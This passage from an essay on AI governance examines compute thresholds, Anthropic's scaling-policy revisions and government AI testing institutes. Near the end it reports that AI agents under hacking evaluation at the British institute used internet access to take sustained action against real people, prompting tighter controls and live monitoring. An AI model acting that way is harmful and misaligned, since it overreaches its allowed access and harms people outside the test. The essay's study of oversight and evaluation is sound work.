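The EU's figure has since entered the American debate too. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. He argued that the leading models use about a hundred times as much and that the cost would fall hardest on smaller developers. Jack Clark had raised much the same worry about the same number in March 2024. Negotiators chose the figure in 2023 for reasons they never published, and it was still being proposed three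 years later, even though many alternatives existed by then.

A lack of alternatives explains the AGI recommendation and the chip limits less well, because officials had alternatives and did not use them. There was already a long literature on why races are dangerous, and the Carnegie Endowment had described three competing approaches to chip exports a month before the Diffusion Rule came out.

#### A small circle of people

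Another explanation is that the people who wrote the research also advised the people who adopted its ideas. Political scientists use the term "instrument constituency" for a network that develops and promotes one type of policy tool. Such a network can get its tool adopted even where another would suit the problem better, and it may look for problems that its tool can solve.

The evidence for this is strong in Anthropic's case, because Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger had all helped create or promote the policies they defended. It is weaker for the executive order, because RAND disputes how much its staff drafted. It is weakest for the other three cases, where it isn't publicly known which researchers, if any, shaped the text.

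Closeness to the drafters would certainly save time, since nobody has to discover a paper whose author is already advising them. It is less clear that it kept criticism out, because supporters had published the objections themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that better algorithms would make a fixed number outdated, and METR warned about reckless competitors. If the same people also advised on the drafting, their warnings were as likely to reach the drafters as the number was. The order nevertheless adopted the number and left out the formula for adjusting it. A number fits into a single line of a legal text, while a formula or a review needs staff and data.

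The policy window best explains the timing in 2023. The shortage of alternatives helps explain why governments chose compute, and the small circle explains how Anthropic could adopt a design before its designers had published it. None of these factors gives officials a reason to revisit a rule once it is in place.

### Rules written to be revised

The drafters in Washington and Brussels knew their numbers would become outdated and instructed officials to update them. Such instructions have a poor record. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American rules that agencies actually revise as evidence arrives. They counted a programme as planned adaptation only if it included an advance commitment to reconsider the rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

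McCray and colleagues assessed 32 federal initiatives, most of them concerned with health, safety or the environment, and found that five qualified. More than half failed because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because they involved no substantive change. These included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without finding out how the old ones had worked, while others found out but changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

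The most complete success was in air pollution regulation. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each of its air quality standards every five years. Agency staff summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. The agency often ran late, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Still, it had adjusted its standard for airborne particles three times since 1980 and changed which particles it measured. The early standard covered all suspended particles. When studies linked smaller particles most strongly to disease, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later set limits for those under 2.5.

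Total particles were a proxy for harm, as training compute is. The agency replaced that proxy when research showed which particles mattered, which a formula that only raises or lowers a number could not have done.

In aviation, safety reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air crash, and Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on DC-10 aircraft. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of them. This approach might suit AI if smaller incidents give warning before a catastrophe, but it would not help with a disaster that came without them.

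The method was already known when officials turned to AI. The International Risk Governance Council held a public conference on it in January 2016, with sessions on self-driving cars and synthetic biology, according to the council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018). Oye and Petersen sat on the scientific committee.

### The Commission's unused power

The EU's updating clause has about half of what McCray and colleagues looked for. The Commission has gathered evidence through its science service's expert studies, but so far it has not changed the threshold. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) also requires it to supplement benchmarks and indicators, not just the threshold, as technology develops, so it could do something like what the American agency did with particles.

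Campaigners could sue the American agency for missing a five-year deadline, but the Commission had no fixed deadline to miss.

Another part of the same Act suggests how much a date matters. The rules on high-risk uses of AI were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament notes that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Legislators responded by postponing the rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit checks, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Industry pressure surely contributed to the delay, but it existed for the compute threshold too, and unlike the threshold, the high-risk rules were going to cause visible trouble on a known day.

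Copying the American schedule would not work, however. Ansari puts the doubling time of training compute for the most advanced systems at about six months. Over a five-year cycle that gives:

5 years ÷ 6 months = 10 doublings, and 2^10 = 1,024-fold growth

Even with yearly reviews, compute would grow fourfold between them. A workable system would probably need a formula for routine adjustments and a slower review of whether compute is still the right thing to measure.

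### Anthropic's frequent revisions

Anthropic, by contrast, made eight revisions in less than three years. The first came after almost thirteen months, and Anthropic's version log lists five between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Some of the changes clearly followed from experience. After one late round of tests, the company concluded that the schedule encouraged rushed work and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Version 3.1 rewrote the threshold for automated AI research because readers had found the wording ambiguous. Some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. Version 3.4 requires the public Risk Reports to show where the company has removed material, but it entitles fewer employees to read the full text (at least 200, instead of everyone with regular clearance).

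Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes something closer to planned adaptation. The company set a goal of matching or beating the bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared the results with those from bounties that ran from April to September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. Neither government attached a measurable target with a date and a comparison to its compute threshold.

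But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. McCray and colleagues found that in all five American programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. Anthropic has moved slightly towards this separation by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The May 2025 change to Anthropic's security standard shows why separation matters, because the company narrowed the requirement days before it had to meet it.

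McCray and colleagues suggest why a company might revise more readily than a government. Agencies worry that nobody will take a rule seriously if it may soon soften, that changing their minds looks weak, and that reviews take money from small budgets. In every case of planned adaptation they found, someone outside the agency had imposed it. A company, by contrast, gets quick, clear feedback from its customers. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985 and people disliked it, the company had the old drink back in shops within three months.

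The comparison only partly fits an AI safety policy. Anthropic quickly sees the downsides of caution, such as delayed products, annoyed customers and rivals who pull ahead. It learns very little about what caution prevents, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Even an honest company that often revises its rules on such evidence will tend to find more reasons to loosen them than to tighten them. The Commission's slowness at least protects its threshold from that pressure, but it may also preserve a number that no longer makes sense.

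California's SB 53 comes closest to separating the two jobs, because a state department reviews the definitions each year and the legislature decides whether to change them. The air quality reviews divide the work in roughly the same way, but SB 53's timetable suits AI better. Legislators can ignore the department's advice, though, so its reviews could end up like the highway agency's studies.

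## What a later revision says about the research behind a policy

These five cases support at least four judgements of the research. The research may have been premature, or it may have been sound but officials dropped its caveats. Good and bad ideas alike may have been reversed for political reasons, or revision may have been planned from the start. Each judgement fits one case well but hardly explains another.

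### Four judgements of the same record

Research can be premature even if nobody made a mistake. Researchers can describe a gap in their knowledge accurately and still do harm by offering officials a design that won't work until someone fills the gap. Other people then build on the design, and the political attention that got it into law may be gone by the time a better version is ready. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that premature rules could become fixed too early or put burdens in the wrong places. Anthropic's first policy is the clearest case of premature research. It needed tests that could show when a model became dangerous, METR wrote at the time that nobody could be sure of getting them, and more than two years later Anthropic still had no clear answer about biological weapons. The AGI recommendation is the weakest case, because the commission's proposal conflicted with much of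 the research on technology races, which had been in print for six years.

The argument for blaming officials is that they drop a paper's caveats because a law needs a line that lawyers can apply. The American compute threshold is the best-documented example, since the order used the number in *Frontier AI Regulation* without the formula for lowering it. But the order kept more of the caveats than this argument suggests. Heim and Koessler judged that both the order and the EU's AI Act used compute mostly as they recommended, to trigger notification and testing. Both texts also directed officials to update the number, but included nothing to make sure they did. The argument fits the Diffusion Rule worst, because nobody had published a proposal for country limits whose caveats officials could drop.

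Officials can also improve on research by departing from it. Heim and Koessler advised against counting compute used after pre-training, but the EU counts it, and its choice looks better now that reasoning models have arrived.

Politics is the obvious explanation for the end of the American reporting rule, since President Trump would presumably have revoked a rule with a perfect threshold just as quickly. One reply is that elections are predictable, so researchers who want a rule to last should consider its legal form. Alstott did take his proposal to Congress, which could have passed a law. Politics explains Anthropic's reversal least well, because the same leaders were in charge throughout and Karnofsky says the main purpose was to correct design flaws.

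Defenders of revision can argue that when nobody knows the right answer, the makers of a policy should expect to replace its first version. On this view, an AI rule left unchanged for three years would be more worrying than one revised several times. Anthropic's smaller changes, such as lengthening the interval between tests after a rushed round, support this argument best. The Diffusion Rule supports it least, because it never operated and so nobody could learn much from it.

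Anthropic's policy is thus the best example both of premature research and of learning. The two judgements rest on the same facts and differ over whether the company could have learned as much without making the promise. It could have run its biology tests for two years and discovered how ambiguous the results were without telling anyone that it would pause. But Karnofsky felt pressure to read the results favourably only because an unfavourable reading would have had serious consequences under the policy, and the jailbreak defences got priority largely because the policy required them. The promise does seem to have taught Anthropic things that a private trial would not have, though some of the harm fell on people who had relied on it.

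### How much a revision should change anyone's mind

An invented example shows why a revision is weak evidence by itself. Suppose there are 200 policies, of which 100 rest on sound research and 100 on weak research. Within three years, officials revise 70 of the sound group and 90 of the weak group. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Someone who knows only that officials revised a particular policy can then work out:

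chance that the research was weak = 90 ÷ (70 + 90) ≈ 56%

The chance was 50 per cent before the revision, and learning of the revision barely changes it, because revision is common in both groups and nearly as frequent in one as in the other.

A sharper sign is a revision made for a reason that critics gave before adoption. Suppose this happens to 15 of the sound policies and 50 of the weak ones:

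chance that the research was weak = 50 ÷ (15 + 50) ≈ 77%

The table adds two variations and shows the result for someone who initially thought only 20 per cent of such policies rested on weak research. All the figures are illustrative.

| What happens within three years | Share of sound policies | Share of weak policies | Chance of weak research, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
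| Any revision | 70% | 90% | 56% | 24% |
| Revision for a reason critics gave before adoption | 15% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| The same, where critics had raised almost every possible objection | 40% | 50% | 56% | 24% |
| No revision | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |

If a policy has enough critics, one of them will have mentioned almost anything that later goes wrong, so a revision that matches an earlier objection is no better evidence about the underlying research than a revision alone. The match is also weak evidence for the Diffusion Rule. The new administration's stated reasons closely matched the earlier objections, but an administration that wants to drop a rule can pick its reasons from existing complaints. The match is stronger evidence in Anthropic's case because the company had no obvious wish to vindicate its critics.

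The last row would be misleading for the EU. With these numbers, three years without a revision is fairly good evidence that the research was sound, which would support the 10^25 threshold, but only because policymakers in the example revise weak policies more often than sound ones. If the Commission would have left the threshold alone whether the research was weak or sound, because it had few staff and a slow procedure, the threshold's survival is no evidence either way. A president who can end a rule with a signature revises rules at a different rate, so even accurate figures for one institution would not apply to another.

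### What to examine instead

A more useful sign would appear much more often in sound research than in weak research, and a later election couldn't change it. What researchers wrote before adoption meets the second requirement. They may have stated the conditions under which their idea would fail, which makes a failure easier for others to demonstrate. They may have answered objections already known in their field. They may also have made forecasts that somebody later checked, which is the only one of these signs that compares the research with what happened.

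It also matters whether officials kept the researchers' caveats when they wrote the policy. If a government adopts a number without the conditions attached to it, the policy's later problems are evidence about a different idea from the one the researchers proposed.

| Case | Stated when the idea would fail | Answered known objections | Forecasts checked | Caveats kept in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
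| US compute threshold | Yes: better algorithms would make a fixed number outdated | Partly; the full reply to critics came ten months after the order | Officials expected the next generation to pass 10^26, and two models had by April 2025 | Use as a filter and a power to update, but no declining formula |
| EU compute threshold | Yes, in the same research | No published reasons for choosing 10^25 | A forecast of 23 models for 2024 against a count of 24, but made after adoption | Use as a filter, a right of rebuttal and a duty to update, so far unused |
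| Anthropic's RSP | Partly: METR doubted that tests would give reliable warning | Competition yes, through an escape clause; a numerical limit on risk no | Policies spread quickly, as METR hoped; strict regulation did not follow | Partly: METR wanted outside checks, and Anthropic relied mostly on its board |
| Manhattan Project for AGI | No | No; the commission did not address the research on races | AGI by 2027, if *Situational Awareness* was the source, is still open | If so, no: the commission left out security and control |
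| AI Diffusion Rule | For compute as a measure, yes; for the country limits, no published research | Partly, and by officials | None, because nobody enforced the limits | No published proposal to compare |

The compute research states its weak points well. Heim and Koessler wrote that other measures become relevant "to the extent that scaling laws cease to hold", and they suggested combining compute with capability tests or the number of users. They also listed reasons for raising a threshold as well as lowering it, such as evidence that the models above it pose little risk. But they didn't name a measurement that regulators could use to decide when to make these changes, which leaves officials free to wait, as the Commission has done.

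The best record of forecasts concerns responsible scaling policies. Christiano, Hubinger, Habryka and Greenblatt all made public forecasts, several with probabilities, so readers can now see who was too optimistic and about what. Hubinger was mostly wrong about governments. He expected, or at least hoped, that they would turn the policies into binding rules. Their failure to do so is weaker evidence about the design of the tests than about the strategy that depended on them. Christiano's estimate that the ASL-3 tests would give warning before a catastrophe remains unchecked, and checking it directly would risk a catastrophe.

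The commission does worst on the first two tests, regardless of any election or later revision. Its report did not explain what would show that a race was a mistake, and that would still be true if Congress had funded the programme in full.

### When adoption depended on the research

A policy's fate reflects on research only if the research had some influence on the policy. Carol Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government, described seven ways in which policymakers use research in a 1979 article, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*:

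- basic research leads to applied research and then to use;
- officials facing a defined problem find or commission an answer;
- researchers, officials, journalists and interest groups work out an answer together;
- people who have already taken a side use research to support it;
- an agency uses the fact that research exists for another purpose, such as deflecting criticism;
- ideas spread gradually and change how people see an issue, which Weiss called enlightenment;
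- research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of their time.

Weiss thought officials rarely solve a problem by looking up the answer in research, though most people imagine it works that way. Among other things, this requires a clear decision, firmly supported findings and the luck of reaching officials while they are deciding. When a single study does affect a decision, she wrote, it is usually a "relatively low-level" one. The choice of 10^26 fits that description. The larger decision was to require companies to report on their most powerful models. That requirement needed a threshold, and one had appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* three months earlier. The finding came in time but was not firmly supported. Without the paper, the order would probably have required much the same reports, but above a different threshold.

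Anthropic's policy depended on research far more than the other four ideas did. Researchers and company staff designed it together, and it would not have existed in that form without their work. Its later trouble is therefore stronger evidence about the research than anything that happened to the others.

The Diffusion Rule looks like an example of enlightenment, in which officials use research, in Weiss's words, "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". The bureau reasoned about chips much as published papers had, without citing them, and then set country limits that no paper had proposed. The rule's withdrawal is evidence about those limits, but it is little evidence about whether controlling chips can work. Weiss also warned that enlightenment spreads bad generalisations along with good ones, and that sensational work can get most of the attention.

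That warning may apply to the AGI recommendation, if *Situational Awareness* influenced it. Otherwise, the recommendation most resembles cases where people use research after making up their minds. Weiss observed that evidence is unlikely to sway such people, which would explain why the commission's proposal did not reflect years of work on the dangers of racing. Kuiken said the idea was his, and he would probably have proposed it whatever researchers had published.

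Some critics suspected companies of using safety policies to deflect criticism or stricter rules. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls such uses tactical and contrasts them with instrumental uses, in which research directly informs a decision. A company can have both motives. Anthropic put a good deal of effort into meeting its ASL-3 standard, which suggests the policy wasn't only for show, but Thomas conceded that the policy had also helped with recruitment.

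### The ideas that nobody fought over

These five ideas are well known because people fought over them, so they can't show how often quickly adopted ideas run into trouble. Five troubled ideas would be a terrible record if governments and companies had adopted only six from the field this quickly, but a respectable one if they had adopted fifty, and the same five would still have received most of the attention. McCray and colleagues came closer to measuring how often American regulatory programmes fail, because they assessed 32 and counted those that came to nothing. To blame speed, we would also need to compare these ideas with ones that officials adopted slowly.

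Nobody has made such a list for AI governance, but a single comparison can test the claim that fast adoption leads to reversal. Government testing of AI models is a good candidate. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended in July 2023 that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine them. That November, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which does such testing inside government.

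Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. These are measures of activity and don't establish that anyone is safer, but finding a flaw before release is a more direct benefit than any yet shown for the compute thresholds.

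The institute's main weakness is that it has no legal power to see a model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from the British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October that the administration had dropped the request. The interruption lasted 17 days, and a longer one could have left the institute with little to test.

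The American institute survived the change of government that ended Executive Order 14110. It had signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described its core mission as unchanged. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

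By November 2026 the centre had another new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who wanted the findings kept apart from politics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had not released it.

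Both governments could draw on the same published ideas about testing, so the quality of that research can't explain why one institute is so much better funded and more open than the other. American and European officials also drew on much the same small literature when they set compute thresholds, but the American rule lasted less than fifteen months, while the European one is still law. In both cases, most of the difference must come from politics and institutions.

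The institutes' survival doesn't show that the research behind them was right, either. Testing is voluntary, so companies have little reason to fight it, and testers can replace an outdated test without new legislation. Testing has also caused harm. In August, the British institute reported that AI agents it was evaluating for hacking ability had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most of the work by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage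 risk.

The institute's advice has at least reached the prime minister with its caveats intact. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the letter, the institute warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read out its conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, including the words "though remain highly uncertain". He wants the G-20 countries to agree on a compact on AI in 2027, but it is not yet known whether the text will include that uncertainty.
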